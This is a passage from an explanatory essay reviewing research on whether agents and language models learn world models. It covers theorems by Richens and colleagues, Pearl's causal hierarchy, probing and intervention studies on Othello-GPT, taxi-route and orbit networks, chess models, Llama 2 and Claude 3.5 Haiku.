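An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. If the goal is to have the engine running at the next step, turning the key is better than switching off, whether the key works three times in ten or nine times in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best choices for goals of this kind can leave the transition probabilities completely undetermined. Predicting the next token looks similarly short-sighted, so this theorem can't be used to show that language models have world models, though they may still have them. A language model also gives a probability for every token, which reveals much more than a choice of action alone.

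The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent works. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the condition, and an investigator could calculate p from its entries, yet a look-up table is the lowest kind of model on Jacob Andreas's scale. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. No real system could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent must therefore compress. I think, on engineering grounds, that compression probably favours something more like a working model, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

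The method can miss rare events. If the car started less than about one time in fifteen, the best agent would bet on no starts in ten attempts, and the investigator would estimate p as zero. Similarly, a driver could be competent at ordinary goals without knowing anything about a skid that happens once in ten thousand bends.

The original proof covers only agents that see the whole state. Cifuentes extends it to agents that see part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, but warns that the extension is odd. The goals concern hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, and after its first action the best policy in the proof moves at random. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

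Requiring one failure rate across all goals is another weak point. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal agent that reacts only to the current state will exceed any failure rate δ below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. They think real agents understand only some parts of their environment. A web-shopping agent, for example, may depend heavily on logging in and be quite wrong about pages it never needs. The paper therefore certifies one transition at a time, using goals that isolate it, and gets an error of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. The procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it suits an examiner who already knows the environment. Researchers use tests based on automata theory to look for comparable gaps in small models.

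These theorems do not establish whether a given language model meets their conditions. Testing that would require comparing the model's success at long goals with the best possible, and outside games and programs it is hard even to list the states. A model that met the conditions in a software project would have to encode how that project responds to changes, but this would not be evidence that it knows anything about wet roads.

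The theorem bears on whether scaling alone is sufficient because it constrains any agent, including a superintelligent one. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If nobody can learn that model in advance, the agent has to learn some of it while acting, and the speed of the environment limits how fast it can learn.

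### Staying competent when conditions change

An earlier theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is about agents that face new conditions instead of new goals. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't test random decisions on the patients.

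Here the environment is a set of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with causal links between them. A shift in conditions is an intervention that changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred and makes one decision. If it decides optimally after every such shift, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to work out the causal links and probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. The proof again uses the point where the agent's decision switches, this time found by mixing interventions in different proportions. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

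This requires more knowledge than achieving new goals does. Suppose the state of a road includes ice and a lit warning sign. An agent that knows the two occur together, and how its actions affect them, can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs that causal knowledge once someone disconnects the sign.

The theorem's requirement that an agent stay competent after every possible shift is demanding. The theorem also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, so it covers diagnosis but not driving. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended it to sequences of decisions that do change the environment.

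Yamin and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows which conditions it is in. Two bends may look identical even though one has black ice and requires different braking. An agent that does nearly as well as possible on both must, by the time it reaches the bend, have something in memory that distinguishes them. That could be just the fact that the bend is icy. Recovering how the car will move requires the further assumption that the memory contains enough information to estimate how well the agent would do at a range of test goals.

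### Seeing and doing

The causal theorem also supports a sceptical argument. If a robust agent must have a causal model, and its training data can't determine that model, then training on those data can't guarantee a robust agent. Richens and Everitt accept this. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained why passive data usually fall short, by separating three kinds of question. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes them as

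- P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that we see X = x;
- P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if we set X to x ourselves;
- P(Yₓ | X = x′, Y = y′), the probability of what Y would have been under x, given that we in fact saw x′ and y′.

The snow chains example from the discussion of Sutton shows how much seeing and doing can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 trips over a mountain pass, 200 of them in snow. Drivers fit chains on 180 of the snowy trips and 20 of the clear ones. In snow the risk of a crash is 10 per cent with chains and 40 per cent without. On a clear road it is 1 per cent either way.

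| | With chains | Without chains |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate in the records | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Crash rate if every car had to follow the rule | 2.8% | 8.8% |

On another pass, weather might make no difference and the chains might be dangerous, with crashes on 9.1 per cent of trips with chains and 2.0 per cent of trips without them. Records that list only chains and crashes would be the same for both passes, even though chains save lives on one and cause deaths on the other. Recording a million more trips would make the percentages more precise but would not show which pass they came from.

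Recording the weather w would help on the first pass, because one could then calculate

P(crash | do(chains)) = Σ_w P(crash | chains, w) · P(w)

This formula weights each kind of weather by how often it occurs, rather than by how often drivers with chains meet it. But it is correct only if the weather affects the use of chains and there is no other, hidden cause, and we can't establish that from the records alone. Richens and Everitt cite a general version of this point, the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

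Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, apply this to agents that operate several software services. An agent may learn perfectly that a shipment follows a payment update and still wrongly predict what happens when it changes the payment itself. They prove that, for a simple linear system with a hidden common cause, the best predictor learned from observation has extra error that never falls below a fixed minimum, however much data it has.

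### Experiments that people have written down

Unlike a list of trips, text also contains reports of experiments and explanations of why drivers fit chains. A model that reads about a trial only observes a sentence, but the sentence gives the result of an intervention. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* limits the impossibility to learners "without supplementary causal knowledge", and text supplies a great deal of that knowledge. Pearl's argument therefore leaves open whether a model trained on text can answer "what if I act?", but it shows that the answer must draw on something beyond the correlations, such as experiments somebody has carried out or causal assumptions that happen to be true.

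A sceptic can reply that the model is then only repeating other people's conclusions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that whenever language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. The paper found that the models of the time were weak even at reciting. How well newer models predict the effects of actions has to be measured, but a model that could only recite would have no basis for predicting those effects in a system that nobody had written about.

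Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a passive learner can do more than that. They trained a network to imitate an expert who faced five variables with unknown causal links. The expert changed each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training examples but strongly influenced it in the test, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. It scored close to the maximum, and its choices matched the best strategy better than they matched rules based on correlation.

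After they gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, a few worked examples of experiments with explanations, it could also apply the strategy to new cases. So passive data can teach a learner how to experiment, and not just what past experiments found. But the network had learned from demonstrations that included experiments, and the system was very simple. It also had to be able to intervene during the test, because the strategy didn't help when it could only observe.

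## Experiments with small models trained on a known world

The researchers in the five-variable experiment could tell whether the network had found the right causes because they had set the causes themselves. Nobody can check a chatbot this way, because nobody has a complete list of the facts behind its training text. Much of the evidence about world models therefore comes from small networks trained on sequences from a world that researchers fully know, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. After every step, a short program can work out the true state and list everything that could legally come next. The researchers can then compare these with the network's output and internal activity. They also control the training data, so they can test the network on situations they left out of it.

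Most of these networks are transformers that learn by predicting the next token, as a language model does in pretraining. Their training data consists only of moves, turns or coordinates.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal requires knowing the current colour of the discs. A list of moves doesn't show this directly, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

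In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can move to (the four central squares are already full at the start). The network was given no information that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

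Li and colleagues then looked for the board with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. These probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 25 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers needed this comparison because a probe is itself trained, and can learn to work out part of the board from traces of the moves that survive even in an untrained network.

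A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also made causal interventions. They adjusted the activity from the fourth layer onwards until the probe's output for one disc changed to a different colour, and then let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the moves that were missing or wrongly included. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such positions never occur in training, so the network can't have relied on memorised continuations of them.

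Earlier linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares on the Othello board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that these probes had been trained to predict the wrong labels. A linear probe for black and white classified 75 per cent of the squares correctly, but one for "mine" (the discs of the player whose turn it is) and "yours" (the opponent's discs) classified 99.6 per cent correctly. The network has little need to represent colours, because the same rule applies to each player in turn. A linear probe also can't convert "mine" into "black", because "mine" means black on odd-numbered turns and white on even ones, and no weighted sum can express a rule of that form.

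This made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed pattern of activity, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

The researchers expected the network to compute the state of the board first and then the legal moves. But in the second half of a game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcut.

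In 2024, jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, participants in a training programme with Nanda, analysed the network further. Their best guess, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, was that it works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be that if the opponent has just played A4 and already holds C4, any disc on B4 now belongs to the opponent. A programmer would write this rule once and apply it along every line on the board, but the network seems to have learned separate versions for different places. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact method.

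Othello-GPT's architecture may explain why it learned local rules. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each move to do this. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. A commenter under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thought it plausible that the network is already close to the best its architecture allows. A language model that writes out its intermediate steps doesn't face the same limit.

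Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 3 to 6 per cent of the results were illegal. Earlier training on ordinary text often made a model worse at Othello.

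Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one network's internal activity to another's and found similarities of 73 to 97 per cent, even when the fitting procedure had no matched positions. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the probes, and a counterexample to the claims of Harnad and of Bender and Koller. But two networks can also resemble each other because both have learned the same shortcuts rather than the board. The networks had trained on only 20,000 games, and the two that reached 97 per cent still predicted illegal moves about a third of the time. The interventions by Li and by Nanda remain much better evidence.

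In 2024, Adam Karvonen applied the approach to chess, where a square can hold any of 12 kinds of piece. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), he concluded, much as the Othello studies had, that language models trained on chess transcripts form a model of the game consistent with the real one. Karvonen's training data included 16 million human games from the website Lichess and 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish, so the network learned from players who were trying to win. Balogh and Jelasity later used the same games to challenge his conclusion.

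### Two checks for coherence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has recovered the rules of its world. They prove that a model that is never wrong about which tokens can come next, after any history, has recovered those rules exactly. But a model can be right nearly all the time without recovering any of them. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

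Vafa and colleagues instead treat the world as a finite automaton, which is a list of states and a rule for which state each legal token leads to. The Myhill-Nerode theorem shows that for any two different states in the most compact form of such a world, at least one continuation is legal from only one of them. The difference may appear only after many steps, so a test has to look at whole sequences. Vafa and colleagues use two checks.

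The first, compression, is whether the network allows the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed when the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent. Suppose a taxi can reach a corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. The streets ahead are the same either way. If the network gives "west" a probability of 5 per cent after one history and 0.2 per cent after the other, it fails because it allows the turn in only one case, treating the same corner as two different places.

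The other check, distinction, is whether the network tells different states apart. Suppose that corners X and Y compare like this over the next two turns:

| Next turns | Legal from X | Legal from Y | Network allows from X | Network allows from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North, north | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| North, east | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| West | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

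If the network's top prediction is "north" at both corners, it gets a perfect score for legal next turns. But it identifies one of the two continuations that are possible only from X, so its recall is one half. It classifies two continuations as possible only from X and is right about one, so its precision is also one half.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these checks to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". One network learned from the shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Another learned from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and another from random wandering. On new journeys, 96 to 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, and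 the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. The checks gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

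There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. First, training only on efficient routes does not teach a network to give any probability to a legal but pointless turn, and the checks count this as a failure to learn the street. The random routes avoid that problem, so the 0.50 in the last row is more informative than the 0.10 in the first. Second, the compression check is very strict. It samples 30 continuations, and a single turn below the threshold in any of them counts as failure. If each continuation had 40 turns, a network that was wrong about one turn in a thousand would still fail about 70 per cent of the time.

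Vafa and colleagues partly answer the second worry by reconstructing a map from 6,400 routes produced by the network trained on random wandering. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they added random mistakes to the same proportion of a set of correct routes. The map from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's mistakes don't look like occasional slips.

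The most practical test involved detours, such as those caused by closed streets. At each turn, with some probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour per turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent. It fell to 66 per cent when the replacement was the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The training routes are about 40 turns long, so at 1 per cent per turn roughly a third of journeys would include a detour. Almost a third of all journeys failed, so it seems that one detour was usually enough to make this network produce an invalid route. The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when the chance of a random detour was 50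 per cent per turn.

These results bear on whether scaling is enough. The network trained on routes in traffic had about 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and about ten times as many routes to learn from, but it scored no better on compression and was no more robust to random detours. The large improvement came with the random routes, which include turns that no sensible driver would take. That network also had about three times as many routes as the one trained on traffic, so quantity may explain some of the improvement. Random games also gave better results in Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello-GPT trained on them scored 0.98 or more on every check, while the version trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression and failed quickly after forced moves. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, under which only agents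 that are competent at a wide range of goals must have a world model.

Changing the training method has helped less so far. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the taxi routes to predict several tokens at once. Their analysis suggests that this makes a network's internal states more similar for histories that lead to the same future, which is what the compression check measures. But multi-token prediction can also create illegal shortcuts. If the training data contain the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, both C and D lead to E, and in a small demonstration the network began to favour a step from A to D that was not in its training data.

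Zhong and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps each look-ahead close to the internal state the network reaches on the true route. Their best version raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of routes that survived detours from 69 to 73 per cent. These gains were small compared with the difference random routes made. Distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29, so the network also merged some places it should have kept apart.

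### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton explained the same paths by forces, which also let him answer questions about many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the forces that explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

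To find out what the predictions were based on, they used an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of the generalisations that the data allow. Somebody who thinks in terms of Newton's laws will generalise from a few examples differently from somebody who thinks in ellipses. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's internal activity.

1. The researchers choose a world model to test for, with a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every history x. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
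2. They make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. They train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset D, which gives a prediction rule m_D.
4. They compare the copies' predictions for new histories.

In the simplest case there are finitely many states and every answer is yes or no. The two quantities to measure are then

P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ) and P( m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

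A network that generalises by state gives the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and often gives different answers when the states differ. Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answered yes would score perfectly on the first.

With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the orbit network did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

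F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They gave the network the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After further training on thousands of other systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance from the sun has no effect at all.

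A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the force can't be worked out from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance. When they also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the formula search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. When they gave a simple method the true states instead of the orbits, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

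The strange formulas show that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five different laws of gravity, because a formula search applied to poor predictions will fit whatever errors are in the sample. The experiment measures how well a network can adapt to a new task from limited examples, so it could miss knowledge that this kind of training fails to draw on. But people want world models largely for adapting to new tasks. Newton's laws, for example, would be of little use if they could only reproduce Kepler's orbits.

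### An opponent that looks for mistakes

A network that makes legal moves in ordinary games may still fail in positions that ordinary games seldom reach. Balogh and Jelasity looked for such failures by playing chess against 24 networks of 86 million parameters each. Half were trained on random games and half on games played by people or chess programs, including the two collections Karvonen used. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time.

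The strongest opponent always plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It wins if the network makes an illegal move. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded from 97 per cent of 1,000 starting positions. The network trained on 16 million human games failed from a little under 40 per cent, but those positions came from its own training data. When the games began with 20 random moves instead, the failure rate rose to 67 per cent, and with 60 it reached 86 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity think that this network looked reliable because its moves kept leading to the kinds of position it had seen in training.

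A sound network would never make an illegal move in any position, and none of the 24 networks was sound. This is a demanding standard, which a person playing blindfold chess would not meet either. Networks trained on more games of the same kind were consistently harder to defeat. Many networks suddenly became unreliable once a game ran longer than any in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so these networks must have learned something that depended on the length of the game.

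The study also tested Vafa and colleagues' method for difficult detours, in which the opponent picks the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This was about as effective as playing at random. Othello-GPT's near-perfect record with detours might therefore not hold against an opponent that looks for its mistakes.

### How a network can have the board and still get the rules wrong

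A coherent model needs both a record of the current state and a rule for what can happen next. A probe could read the current state from the taxi networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but the networks lacked a consistent set of streets leading out of each place.

Training on the next token also rewards a network for keeping only as much of the state as it needs for prediction. In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the true boards. The networks were also more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. A network that keeps only the information it needs to identify legal next moves may do poorly on tasks that depend on other details of the board.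 Over a whole game, a difference between two boards will usually affect some later move, so training on prediction still favors representing that difference, though the effect may be weak if the difference rarely matters.

These networks had still learned something about the board beyond the next move. A transformer trained on Othello moves later learned to tell whether black or white had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for one trained from scratch.

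It is harder to say whether the chess networks used the board positions that probes found in them. Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to report the board as well as the next move, and this made almost no difference to how often they broke the rules. When an opponent that tried to confuse the board probe got one of the better-trained networks to make an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal in the position the probe read, so the network contained the information that ruled the move out. The changes to a network that would improve its board reading were also almost unrelated to those that would improve its moves.

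Balogh and Jelasity infer that the board has little causal influence in most of their networks. That seems too strong, because their probes read only the last layer. By then a network may already have used the board to choose a move and no longer connect the two. Li and Nanda intervened in earlier layers and found a large effect, though in Othello rather than chess. Similar interventions throughout the chess networks would be a better test.

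### From small networks to large ones

The Othello experiments show that a network trained to predict the next token can learn an internal representation of the board and use it to produce its output, even though the training data contain no boards. This refutes the claim that this kind of training can never produce a representation of the underlying state. The taxi and orbit experiments show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent model. Neither set of experiments shows which parts of the world a large language model represents well.

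Large models have some advantages. Their training text contains street maps, rule books and physics lessons, whereas the orbit network was trained only on coordinates. Their text also covers a far wider range of situations, and range mattered more than quantity in the taxi experiment. But Othello-GPT was trained on more than a billion moves in a world of 64 squares, and trillions of words cover the world people write about much less thoroughly. Most writing also describes sensible behaviour, which is more like shortest routes than random wandering. Reinforcement learning may help, because a model that tries things makes mistakes and then has to continue from situations that a competent author would seldom describe.

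These papers offer only limited and old direct evidence on large models. In the taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, it treated them consistently only 21 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after the other.

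The orbit paper includes a small test of three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet around a sun and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Anyone who recognised an inverse-square law could have done this with a calculator, and the models' training text certainly covered Newton, but most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are several generations behind those of late 2026, so it is weak evidence about current models. It does show that a model can be trained on text containing a law and still fail to recognise where the law applies.

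## What has been found inside large language models

Some of the facts behind a chatbot's training text are easy to look up, such as where cities are and when famous people died. Researchers can check a large model's internal activity against these facts, much as they checked Othello-GPT's activity against the board.

### Reading a map out of Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to recover a map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 language models. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places that people look up fairly often on Wikipedia, including cities, lakes and buildings.

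1. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activity in every layer at the name's last token. In the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, one layer's activity is a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. They fitted a linear probe to the activity for some of the places. The probe multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a latitude. Another 8,192 weights give the longitude.
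3. They applied the same weights to places they had held back, and compared the output with the true coordinates.

The fitting step looks for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the activity for one place and the matching row of Y is its coordinates. The term with λ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places.

For the largest model the probe reached an R² of 0.911, on a scale where always guessing the average position scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The typical error was therefore about 30 per cent of the spread of the places. If latitudes had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, for example, the typical error would be 6 degrees, or about 660 kilometres, which is accurate enough to distinguish Spain from Sweden but not Madrid from Seville. For the smallest Llama 2 model the probe reached 0.881. The method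 also worked for the years in which historical figures died (0.835), but much less well for places within New York City (0.359), many of which are obscure.

A probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn to give every French place the coordinates of the middle of France, and do the same for other countries. The geography would then be in the probe's weights, not in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Lower is better, and chance would give 0.5. Leaving countries out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot.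 Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, and they accept that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

On Jacob Andreas's scale, this representation is a map rather than an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system), because it is static. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves say that it isn't a causal model of how the world changes.

Text often mentions where cities are, so a map is perhaps the least surprising thing to find. Colour is more interesting, because a model trained only on text gets no visual input. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) studied how far apart such models place different colours. These distances closely matched how different the colours look to people, and the match improved in larger models, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*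 (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement from photographs by counting which colours occur near each other. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match unlikely, because much besides perception affects how people use colour words.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

As with Othello-GPT, a probe can read facts that the model never uses, so researchers also need to change the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with one neuron in the smallest Llama 2 whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title, its creator and the words "was written in 19", and held the neuron's activity at different values. Changing this neuron alone could change the decade the model predicted.

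Even interventions can mislead researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probes, and sometimes causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found, using standard statistics, that parts of its brain seemed to respond. The paper recommends testing every explanation against a specific alternative, as the Othello researchers did when they also probed an untrained network.

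The best-known causal study of a large model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised how a similar sentence ends.

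Lindsey and colleagues argued that single neurons were hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", each active for something narrower, such as Texas. In this replacement, they traced how features influenced one another to produce the answer "Austin". They found a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with "capital", to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skipped Texas.

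The replacement only approximates Claude, so the path was a hypothesis, which they tested in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and the model named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

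If the model had only memorised the whole sentence, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital. Training may also favour the intermediate step because it requires storing fewer facts. To answer ten questions about the home state of each of 1,000 cities, a network could memorise 10,000 answers, or it could learn which state each city is in and ten facts about each of the 50 states, a total of 1,500 facts.

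The study provides more limited evidence about models in general. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that they chose to present successes, and that even these cover a small part of what the model does. They offer the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist.

Another of their cases bears on the claim that predicting the next token is short-sighted. Claude had to add a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the new line. When the researchers suppressed these and activated a feature for "green", the last word of the line changed. They found words chosen in advance in about half the poems they examined. So a model that writes one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead, though planning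 a rhyme doesn't require knowing how the world responds to actions.

Unlike the fact that Dallas is in Texas, a record of the current state has to change as events unfold. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for such records in language models processing a text. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, linear probes could recover an entity's changing properties and relations from the models' activity at different points in the text. This is similar to the Othello result, but for situations described in ordinary words. Newer tools could take this further. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, turns the activity of a middle layer into a list of concepts. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, like "Texas", more reliably than earlier versions did. They present this work as preliminary.

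### Do models of text and models of images converge?

All these studies look in the model for a fact that the researchers already know. Huh and colleagues asked more broadly whether models that learn from different kinds of data arrive at similar representations. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that these models converge on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

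The vectors in a language model and a vision model can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model. The alignment score for N pairs is

(1/N) Σᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / k

where Tᵢ is the set of neighbours of caption i and Vᵢ is the set of neighbours of picture i. The usual version has 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. If the language model puts the caption of a lighthouse photograph near ten other captions, and two of these belong to pictures that the vision model puts near the lighthouse, that pair scores 0.2. Chance gives about 0.01.

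The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the score. But the highest score was about 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The score seems too low to justify saying that the models have a common representation, though it is far above chance for models with no shared training data.

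They also give a theoretical argument. In an idealised world where every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, a certain kind of learner gives any two observations a and b vectors whose product is

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

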